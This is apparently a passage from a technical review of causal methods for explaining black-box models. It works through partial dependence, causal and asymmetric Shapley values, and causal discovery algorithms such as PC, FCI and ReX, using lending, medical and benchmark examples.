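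In the lending example, the analyst can treat the formula as a function of A, I and Z that ignores A. Changing A from 0 to 1 then has a total effect of −1.2 and a direct effect of 0, so the whole effect is indirect. As a member of group 0, the rejected applicant would have had a 75% chance of scoring 4.5 and would have gained 1.5 on average. This is more than 1.2 because members of group 1 who already live in favoured areas would gain nothing. Loftus, Bynum and colleagues write in *Model-agnostic explanations and their limitations* that partial dependence and SHAP always give zero for an attribute that the model does not receive, so they can detect only direct discrimination. This is true of marginal SHAP but not of conditional SHAP, which gave A a value of −0.3.

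Partially controlled effects are useful when a law or policy allows some paths and not others. Suppose again that the lender adds the second flag W, whose effect cancels that of neighbourhood, so the total effect of A is zero. The effect is −1.2 if the auditor holds W fixed and lets neighbourhood respond, and +1.2 if the auditor holds neighbourhood fixed and lets W respond. Someone who considers W, but not neighbourhood, a legitimate criterion would report −1.2.

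The sign can also reverse in real data. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the level of a protein called p44/42 from measurements of other proteins and signalling molecules in human cells. Karen Sachs and colleagues had published the data in 2005, and a causal graph is available for them. As the level of another protein, PKA, increased, the total curve rose, while partial dependence, accumulated local effects and SHAP all showed an overall fall. PKA affects several of the network's other inputs, and only the total curve includes those effects. A biologist planning to raise PKA would want the total curve, but it describes the network's predictions, assuming the published graph is correct. Loftus and colleagues were not trying to settle the biology and did not test the curve against an experiment.

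### Shapley values that use a causal graph

A total effect covers one feature at a time, so the total effects of several features need not add up to a prediction. Because Shapley values do add up to the prediction, researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into them.

Ordinary Shapley values average over every order in which features can become known, so if one feature completely determines another, the two can end up sharing credit equally. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) think that the cause should sometimes get all the credit. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, they give up the symmetry axiom and average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects, filling in absent features conditional on those present. The user does not need a complete causal graph. For a neural network that predicted income from census data, they only required age, sex, native country and race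 to come before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts features such as marital status and occupation.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, kept all the orders and changed the filling instead:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The absent features respond to the known ones only as far as the graph allows. To see the difference, suppose that the lender's software passes A to the formula, which ignores it. If A causes Z, setting A = 1 lowers the expected score from 4 to 3.4, just as seeing A = 1 does. But if A and Z are associated only because some third factor affects both, setting A leaves Z alone and the expected score stays at 4. For the rejected applicant, income always gets −0.5, and the other two features get:

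| Shapley values | A, if A causes Z | Z, if A causes Z | A, if they share a cause | Z, if they share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Conditional | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Asymmetric | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Causal | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0 | −1 |

Only the causal version gives A no credit when A has no effect on neighbourhood. Asymmetric values can't distinguish this case because they reduce to conditional values when the order of A and Z is unknown.

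None of the four values for A in the first column equals the total effect of −1.2. The causal value is a quarter of it because Shapley values compare the applicant with the average over both groups, which halves the effect, and A adds nothing in the half of the orders where Z is already known when A enters, which halves it again. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) notes that causal Shapley values differ from the causal effects that back-door adjustment gives. An auditor who wants to know how much group membership lowers scores should report the total effect.

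Heskes and colleagues illustrate their method with a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted about 6,200 rentals for each of two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, when the temperature was about 13°C. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Asymmetric values attributed them mostly to season, while causal values divided them between season and temperature, and so could reflect that 13°C is cool for October and warm for December.

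They also point out that asymmetric values can change abruptly when someone adds an arrow of zero strength to the graph. Take a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips is heads. The average output is 1/2, and knowing one coin does not change the expected output. When the output is 1, whichever coin becomes known second gets the whole remaining 1/2, so averaging over both orders gives each coin 1/4. If the graph includes a zero-strength arrow from the first coin to the second, the asymmetric values become 0 for the first coin and 1/2 for the second, while the causal values stay at 1/4 each.

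Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, object to both methods. Asymmetric values can give all the credit to the original cause and none to the variables it works through, while causal values make a feature look less important just because the graph also includes its effects. Shapley Flow instead gives credit to the arrows in the graph. Suppose that everyone in group 0 lived in a favoured area and nobody in group 1 did. For the rejected applicant, asymmetric values would give −1 to group and 0 to neighbourhood, and causal values would give −0.5 to each. Shapley Flow would give −1 to the arrow from group to neighbourhood and −1 to the arrow from neighbourhood to the score. This doesn't count the same loss twice, because credits have to add up only across a cut that separates the original causes from the score, and any such cut crosses just one of these two arrows. *Feature Attribution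 in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) also argues that methods which intervene on variables cannot capture what happens along individual links.

Assigning credit to each arrow in the causal graph is probably most useful to a lender that has to fix its formula, because it shows where the disparity enters. It also requires the most detailed graph. The software package *shapr* needs only a partial causal order and, for each group of features with no order among them, whether a hidden common cause links them. *Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the graph from data, which is itself a hard problem.

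Janzing and colleagues use "interventional" for marginal values, whereas *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* uses it for interventions whose effects spread through a causal graph. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* sensibly recommends that every paper reporting Shapley values name the value function it used.

### From the prediction to the outcome

Everything so far concerns the lender's score. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, asked when a curve computed from a model also shows an effect on the real outcome Y. They noticed that the formula for partial dependence has the same form as Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment. If R stands for all the other inputs, the two are

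PD(x) = E_R[f(x, R)]

E[Y | do(X = x)] = E_R[E[Y | X = x, R]]

They agree if f(x, r) equals the true average outcome among cases with those inputs, and R satisfies Pearl's back-door criterion:

- No feature in R is downstream of X.
- R blocks every back-door path, meaning every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.

R blocks a path if it contains a common cause or an intermediate variable on that path. A collider blocks a path unless R contains the collider or one of its descendants.

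In the repayment example from the first section, neighbourhood (Z) has no effect on repayment. If a perfect model receives both group (A) and Z, its partial dependence on Z is correctly flat. If the lender removes A from the inputs, the best model's partial dependence on Z rises by the misleading 12 percentage points, because the path from neighbourhood back through group to repayment is now open. A lender that leaves out race to avoid discrimination can therefore make neighbourhood look like a cause of repayment.

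Adding inputs can also introduce bias. Suppose C affects both X and Y, A affects X and C, and B affects C and Y. A model without C omits a confounder. But C is also a collider between A and B, so a model that includes C but neither A nor B opens a new path from X to Y. The model must therefore include C and at least one of A and B.

Zhao and Hastie applied their reading to air pollution and house prices in 506 areas around Boston. In three kinds of model, the partial dependence of predicted price on nitrogen oxides was fairly flat until about 0.67 parts per 10 million and then dropped. This would be the effect of pollution on prices if pollution didn't affect any other input and the other inputs blocked every back-door path. Zhao and Hastie find the first assumption quite reasonable, but it is open to doubt because one input describes the residents' social class, and richer people may move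 away from polluted areas. Zhao and Hastie admit that confounders missing from the data could also explain the drop.

The curves are still useful when other inputs are downstream of X. Zhao and Hastie give the example of how distance from Boston's employment centres affects house prices. Location is unlikely to be an effect of anything else in the data, so they estimate its total effect from a plain scatter plot, in which prices rise with distance. In the ICE curves, which hold crime and the other inputs fixed, predicted prices fall with distance, mainly very close to the centres. They interpret this to mean that people pay more to live near work if the areas are otherwise alike, but that the drawbacks of central areas, such as crime, outweigh this.

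A real effect can also be a bad guide to a new policy. Zhao and Hastie cite a model by Rich Caruana and colleagues, trained on hospital records, that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. The hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital used the model to decide who needs intensive care, it would withhold the treatment that produced the low death rate. The hospital would instead need to know the effect of asthma under ordinary care, but the records contain few patients from whom to estimate it.

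### When the model is wrong between the data points

The back-door reading also requires f to be close to the true average outcome, including for combinations of inputs that rarely occur. Zhao and Hastie's data on 398 car models show how this condition can fail. Acceleration time is strongly associated with fuel economy, but its partial dependence was small in every fitted model and differed in direction between them.

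The random forest in the salary simulation is a clearer case. Its direct curve rises with parental income, although the true effect at fixed funding is negative. Loftus and colleagues found no trend when they plotted the forest's ordinary errors against parental income or funding. A trend appeared only when they computed the errors under interventions on parental income, letting both funding and the true salary respond. This check requires a causal equation for the outcome, which is usually what the analyst is trying to find.

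### When the outcome causes an input

Many models predict a cause from its effects, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose follows

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, with mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and U is noise with standard deviation 10. Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes. The best possible model of diabetes from C and G has log-odds of

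0.4(G − 85 − 0.4C) − 9.73

At a glucose level of 130, the model gives a 21% probability of diabetes after an average breakfast and less than 0.1% after a large one with C = 100, because the large breakfast explains the high reading. Every ICE curve for C falls, and so does partial dependence, even though one large breakfast does not protect anyone against diabetes. The back-door criterion fails because breakfast affects glucose.

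The total curve gives the right answer for breakfast. If C rises by 1 in the world, glucose rises by 0.4, the expression in brackets stays the same, and the average prediction does not change. The answer is right because the model is perfect and breakfast shares no causes with the other variables. The total curve for glucose is misleading about the disease. Raising a patient's glucose from outside would raise the predicted probability but would not give the patient diabetes, since the arrow runs from diabetes to glucose.

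Causal Shapley values don't solve this problem. In half of the orders glucose is already fixed when breakfast enters, so a large breakfast still gets a negative value. Martin and Haufe propose to intervene on the features that are already known and merely observe the one under study:

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Setting glucose from outside cuts its link with breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets a value of exactly zero. Glucose keeps a positive value, but this means only that glucose is informative about diabetes. The method also assumes no hidden common causes.

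### Is the graph too much to assume?

All of these corrections depend on a causal graph, and a wrong graph can produce a wrong curve. In another simulation by Loftus and colleagues, X affects two mediators, M₁ = X³/2 and M₂ = X³/4, each with added noise, and the outcome is M₁² + M₂² − X²/2 plus noise. The total curve of a perfect model is therefore 5x⁶/16 − x²/2 plus a constant. They also tried a graph with the arrow between X and M₁ reversed. X then no longer affects M₁, and if the equation for M₂ stays the same, the coefficient of x⁶ drops from 5/16 to 1/16. The model's fit to the data would not reveal the mistake, because the model is the same under both graphs.

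Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, argues that analysts make causal assumptions even when they leave out the causal graph. Anyone who bases advice on changing one input and keeping the rest fixed has assumed that no input causes another, which is rarely true. Sometimes it cannot be true, as in a model Loftus and colleagues mention whose inputs include population, GDP and GDP per capita. Nobody could change one of these and hold the other two constant.

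This reply succeeds against people who use partial dependence to predict what a change in the world would do. It doesn't affect those who only want to know how the formula responds to its inputs, because the proof that partial dependence shows the direct effect doesn't require a graph.

An incomplete graph can also be enough. To find the total effect of one feature on the prediction, the analyst needs to know only how that feature affects the inputs downstream of it. In the lending example, the analyst needs to know what share of each group lives in favoured areas, and that no common cause links group and neighbourhood.

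Questions about individuals require more information than questions about averages. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) assumes that the analyst knows the graph but not the equations. One of its measures is the sufficiency score, the probability that a rejected person would have been approved if one attribute had been different. The rejected applicant's 75% chance of living in a favoured area if they had been in group 0 depends on the equations in the first section. The graph and the data alone allow anything from 75% to 100%, because they do not determine whether the same people would get Z = 1 in both groups. If incomes are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the sufficiency score for group membership among rejected members of group 1 is between 58% and 77%. The average total effect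 is −1.2 at both ends of this range. *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI*, a doctoral thesis, presents a faster way to approximate such bounds.

A total effect also holds only if nobody interferes with the variables between the cause and the effect. Beckers describes a lender that approves people whose income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000, where savings equal an initial deposit plus 30% of income. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and qualifies. If the lender says only that the income and deposit are high enough, the applicant may spend 20,000 of the savings and be refused. Beckers therefore wants an explanation to list the variables that people must leave alone for it to hold.

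### Bands from several candidate graphs

If experts disagree about the graph, the analyst can compute the curve under each candidate and show the range. In the salary example, Loftus and colleagues consider a second graph in which parental income does not affect school funding. With the exact salary formula, raising P from 0.5 to 1 increases the average prediction by 1 under the original graph and lowers it by 0.75 under the alternative. A user who can't rule out either graph therefore doesn't know the direction of the total effect, although the direct curve is the same under both.

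The band is not a confidence interval, and the true curve can lie outside it if the true graph is not among the candidates. The candidates can come from experts or from an algorithm that searches data for causal structure. Loftus and colleagues used such an algorithm on breast tumour data, and it could not determine the direction of the link between the size and the shape of the cells. They drew the curves for a random forest's predictions with an arrow from shape to size, an arrow from size to shape, and no arrow. The total curve for cell shape depended noticeably on this choice, so reporting a single curve would have meant choosing a direction that the data did not determine.

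## Recovering causal structure

Causal discovery means inferring a causal graph from data, as the algorithm for the breast tumour measurements tried to do. Researchers combine it with black-box models for two purposes. One is to graph what causes a model's predictions, with the prediction as one of the variables. The other is to graph what causes what in the world, using the model only as a tool. For the lender, the first graph would have an arrow from neighbourhood to score. Under the repayment rates in the first section, the second would have no arrow from neighbourhood to repayment.

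### Arrows from independence

*A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) cites Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle: if two variables are associated, one causes the other or a third variable causes both. Selection can also create an association, such as one between income and neighbourhood when only approved applicants are studied. A single association is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the pattern of associations among three or more variables can rule out some causal graphs.

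The PC algorithm, which takes its name from Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses these patterns. Russo and Toni (2023), in *Shapley-PC*, describe its three steps:

1. Link every pair of variables. Then remove a link if the two variables are independent, either outright or among cases with the same values of some other variables. Record those other variables as the separating set.
2. Find three variables linked in a row whose outer two are not linked to each other. If the middle one is not in the separating set of the outer two, it is a collider, so both arrows point to it.
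3. Direct any other link for which the opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle.

Suppose the analyst runs PC on group A, neighbourhood Z and the score. Group and score are associated, but not among applicants with the same Z, so the algorithm removes the link between them. Neighbourhood is in the separating set, so it is not a collider. This leaves three possible graphs:

- A → Z → score
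- A ← Z ← score
- A ← Z → score

These graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same independences. No amount of additional data of the same kind would distinguish them, so PC leaves both directions open.

An analyst who has income, neighbourhood and score can determine the direction of both arrows. Income and neighbourhood are independent among all applicants, but among those who score exactly 4, income is 4 if Z = 0 and 2 if Z = 1. The score is therefore a collider, meaning that the arrows from income and neighbourhood both point to it. If the analyst includes all four variables, only the link between group and neighbourhood remains undirected.

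PC assumes no causal cycles and no hidden variable that affects two of the measured ones. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the graph's structure and not from coincidence. The lender's second flag, W, violates faithfulness because its effect exactly cancels that of neighbourhood, which makes group and score independent. If the analyst again used only A, Z and the score, PC would remove the link between group and score in its first test, with an empty separating set. It would then classify neighbourhood as a collider and draw an arrow from score to neighbourhood.

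The algorithm also gives wrong results when one variable exactly duplicates another. If the data include spending, and it always equals income, neither variable adds information about the score once the other is known. PC therefore removes the links between both variables and the score, and neither appears to affect it.

### Hidden common causes

Fast Causal Inference (FCI) allows for hidden variables. It also starts by removing links, but it can give a more cautious answer about the ones that remain:

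| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X is a cause of Y, perhaps through other variables |
| X ↔ Y | neither causes the other, and a hidden variable affects both |
| X ∘→ Y | X causes Y, a hidden variable affects both, or both are true |

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, use FCI to find out what causes an image classifier's predictions. A single pixel explains very little, so they work with features that people can name, such as the shape of a bird's wing:

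1. Train the classifier on the pixels and record its predictions.
2. Run FCI on the readable features and the prediction, with the constraint that the prediction cannot affect the features.
3. Read off which features are causes, possible causes or non-causes of the prediction.

An auditor needs only a set of labelled images and the model's predictions for them, not access to the model itself.

Sani and colleagues first tested the method on 5,000 simulated images of bars, circles and rectangles. The target depended only on vertical bars and circles, but circles and horizontal bars made rectangles more likely. A neural network reached 81% accuracy on new images, which was close to the maximum possible because the target was partly random. The researchers then left circles out of the list of features, since real annotations often omit something important. FCI correctly identified vertical bars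 as a possible cause of the prediction and drew a double-headed arrow between rectangles and the prediction.

The horizontal bars make the second result possible. They are unrelated to the prediction among images with the same vertical bars, but become related to it if the analyst also holds rectangles fixed. Rectangles are therefore a collider, so the link between rectangles and the prediction has an arrowhead at the rectangles' end. The constraint puts another arrowhead at the prediction's end. A link with arrowheads at both ends means the two share a hidden common cause, in this case the circles.

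### Birds and chest X-rays

Sani and colleagues then trained a network to sort bird photographs into nine groups, with 87% accuracy. They ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data, using 26 features, and counted how often it identified each feature as a cause or possible cause of the prediction. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were identified most often. LIME and SHAP highlighted parts of the bird but could not distinguish wing pattern from wing shape, because both are in the same place. But the FCI counts include the ambiguous ∘→ links, so even a feature with a high count might only share a hidden cause with the prediction.

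The third test used 239 chest X-rays, about half from patients with pneumonia, and seven findings from radiologists' reports. The most stable possible causes of the network's predictions were collapsed lung tissue, infiltration and fluid around the lungs. Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant. But they chose control images whose reports listed no findings, so every image with a finding came from a pneumonia patient. A network that responded to some other sign of pneumonia would still have made predictions associated with these findings.

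Nobody knows the true graph for either network. Sani and colleagues suggest checking such results by editing images realistically and seeing whether the predictions change. An auditor who can query the model could start with that experiment. Sani and colleagues describe an informal version in which Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun". When someone changed the skin to beige, the label became "monocular". One edited image can't establish a general pattern, but it is more direct evidence that skin colour affected the label than any association between the two would be.

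### Choosing and testing concepts

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) points out that concepts can affect a classifier's output only through the image. Anyone with access to the model can see its output for a given image, but it is harder to know how the image would look if a concept were different.

In *CHIME* (Biswas, 2022), people supply the concepts. The method extracts heatmaps from a vision model, and crowd workers describe the highlighted areas. It combines their descriptions into a list of concepts, runs causal discovery on these concepts, and estimates each one's effect on the prediction. Biswas found evidence that the explanations reflected the concepts behind two models' predictions. However, the method can consider only concepts that people notice in the heatmaps, and heatmaps can miss a blurred background even when a model relies on it. Causal discovery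 cannot add missing concepts, although it can remove irrelevant ones.

In *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021) instead learn concepts from the images without labels, and favour those that strongly affect the classifier's output. Sani and colleagues had considered several other automatic methods and found none suitable, because the features were not always ones a person could recognise or change. They suspect human judgment may be indispensable at this stage.

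*OCCAM* (2026) tests by experiment whether a concept affects a classifier's predictions, instead of inferring this from associations. It proposes concepts for each image without a fixed list, removes them one at a time, and records how the classifier's scores change. It then combines the results from many images into a general description of the model. The method needs only query access to the classifier. However, the edited images can look unnatural, so the scores may change partly because of the editing itself.

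*CausalXRL* (2026) extends causal discovery to reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error. It builds causal graphs from records of an agent's experience, and these graphs predicted behaviour accurately on four benchmarks. Accurate prediction is only weak evidence that the arrows in a graph are right, because a variable's effects can predict it as well as its causes can.

### Importance and the Markov blanket

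The same problem arises when someone uses a model to learn about the world. Suppose X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + noise

If X₁ and both noise terms are standard normal, the best prediction of Y from the two features is (X₁ + X₂)/2. The average absolute marginal SHAP value is 0.40 for X₁ and 0.69 for X₂, because X₂ varies more. Yet intervening on X₂ does not change Y. Raising X₁ by 1 raises Y by 1 on average, which is twice the coefficient of X₁ in the model.

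The features that a perfect model needs make up the target's Markov blanket, which consists of the target's parents, its children, and the other parents of its children. Once these features are known, no other feature adds information about the target. In the diabetes example, glucose is a child of the disease and breakfast is another parent of glucose, so both are in the blanket although neither causes diabetes. Suppressor variables can belong to the blanket in the same way.

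Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, study Shapley values that measure how much a feature improves prediction. They prove that, under faithfulness, a feature improves prediction in every coalition if and only if it is a parent or a child of the target. The separate terms of the Shapley formula can therefore show which features are directly linked to the target, but not which of them are causes.

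In practice, importance scores may not even identify the blanket. Renero, Maestre and Ochoa (2025), in *ReX*, trained boosted trees to predict Y in three simulated structures, with 50 datasets for each:

| Structure | Mean absolute SHAP value of X | Mean absolute SHAP value of Z |
|---|---|---|
| X ← Z → Y | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| X → Z → Y | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| X → Z ← Y | 0.56 | 0.87 |

The two highest scores, both in the last row, belong to features that have no effect on Y. In the first two rows, X is outside the blanket but still gets a large score, and in the second it ranks above Y's direct cause. Renero and colleagues attribute X's scores to coalitions in which Z is missing and X helps to replace it. But TreeSHAP gives a score of zero to any feature that no tree splits on, so the trees must also have split on X, which was almost identical to Z.

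### Evidence about direction

An experiment is the most direct way to find the direction of an arrow. If an analyst sets X₂ at random and Y does not vary with it, X₂ is not a cause of Y. Time order can also rule out some arrows. Since people belong to a group before they choose an address, the undirected link in the lending graph must be A → Z if no hidden variable affects both.

Without an experiment or a known time order, an analyst can sometimes infer which of two variables is the cause by making assumptions about noise. In an additive noise model, the effect equals some function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. Suppose Y = X + noise, where X and the noise are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. At every value of X, Y varies over a range of length 1. But X can be anywhere from 0 to 1 when Y = 1, and only from 0 to 0.1 when Y = 0.1. If Y were the cause, the noise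 would depend on Y, so only X → Y fits the model. If the relationship is linear and both variables are normally distributed, the two directions fit equally well, and this method cannot identify the cause.

### Shapley values inside discovery algorithms

Renero and colleagues accept that a high Shapley value doesn't imply causation. Their method, ReX, uses the values to select candidates, and looks for other evidence about direction:

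1. For each variable, train a neural network and a set of boosted trees to predict it from all the others.
2. Compute SHAP values on repeated samples of the data. Each time, group the features by their values and keep the group with the highest average.
3. Keep the links that appear in a large enough share of the samples.
4. Direct each link with the additive noise test.
5. Combine the graphs from the two kinds of model. If there is a cycle, reverse or remove the link whose SHAP values match the target variable worst.

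The directions therefore come mainly from step 4, which doesn't involve explaining a model. The test considers two variables at a time, so it can give the wrong direction when a third variable affects both. Step 2 can also create false links. In the structure X → Z ← Y, X has a high SHAP value for Y, so ReX might link them. PC would remove that link in its first test, because X and Y are independent.

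Russo and Toni's method, Shapley-PC, does not use a predictive model at all. It applies the Shapley formula to the p-values of independence tests in order to find colliders more reliably. To decide whether M is a collider between X₁ and X₂, it computes

φ(M) = Σ_S w(S) [p(X₁, X₂ | S ∪ {M}) − p(X₁, X₂ | S)]

Here p(X₁, X₂ | S) is the p-value of a test of whether X₁ and X₂ are independent given the variables in S, and w(S) is the usual Shapley weight. A negative φ means that conditioning on M makes X₁ and X₂ look less independent on average, so the algorithm treats M as a collider.

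Russo and Toni give an example in which M really is a collider, there is one other variable W, and two of the four tests give the wrong answer:

| Variables held fixed | p-value | Conclusion at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | independent (correct) |
| M | 0.01 | dependent (correct) |
| W | 0.10 | independent (wrong) |
| M and W | 0.75 | independent (wrong) |

The result is 0.5 × (0.01 − 0.70) + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.10) = −0.02 (the paper gives −0.03), so Shapley-PC finds the collider, which three earlier variants of PC miss. But if the p-value of 0.75 were 0.80, φ would be slightly positive and Shapley-PC would miss the collider too. When two variables are independent, the p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a difference between two large p-values can easily be due to chance.

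*Causal SHAP* runs PC first, reversing the order used in ReX. It then estimates causal effects from the resulting graph and uses them to adjust the SHAP values, so a mistake in the graph carries over into the explanation.

### How much the benchmarks show

Renero and colleagues compared ReX with six established algorithms on the protein data from the previous section and on simulated credit data with 12 variables. GES and NOTEARS search for the graph with the best overall score, while CAM and LiNGAM make particular assumptions about the equations. Precision is the share of an algorithm's arrows that are correct, recall is the share of true arrows that it finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

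| Algorithm | Precision, protein data | Recall, protein data | F1, protein data | F1, credit data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| FCI | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| PC | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| CAM | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| GES | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| NOTEARS | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| LiNGAM | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

ReX has the highest F1 on both datasets, but the comparison favours it. Renero and colleagues tuned its prediction models for each dataset and used repeated sampling to stabilise its links. Most of the other algorithms ran with default settings and no such stabilising step. The scoring also counts an arrow as correct only if it points the right way, which disadvantages PC and FCI because they leave some directions open by design.

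The recall scores for the protein data seem to be calculated from different lists of true arrows. ReX's unrounded score of 0.471 is consistent with finding 8 of 17 arrows, while the scores of FCI, PC, GES, NOTEARS and LiNGAM are consistent with a list of 19. If ReX found 8 of 19, its recall would equal FCI's and its F1 would be about 0.58, still the highest.

The benchmarks are also easier than most real problems. In the protein data, the researchers told every algorithm that six of the 11 molecules could not affect the other five, which rules out 30 of the 110 possible arrows. The accepted graph for these data comes from experiments, but it is simplified and leaves out suspected feedback loops. Renero and colleagues also simulated 200 other datasets, on which ReX had an F1 of 0.71. None of these had hidden common causes or accidental independences, so the results don't show how ReX would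 perform with either.

Russo and Toni report that Shapley-PC consistently outperformed earlier versions of PC in simulations, but PC may not be the strongest competitor. *Efficient SAGE Estimation via Causal Structure Learning* (2023) cites two large benchmark studies in which greedy searches for the best-scoring graph, such as GES, outperformed methods based on independence tests. In the table, GES beats PC on the credit data but not on the protein data, so an algorithm's rank on one dataset does not reliably predict its rank on another.
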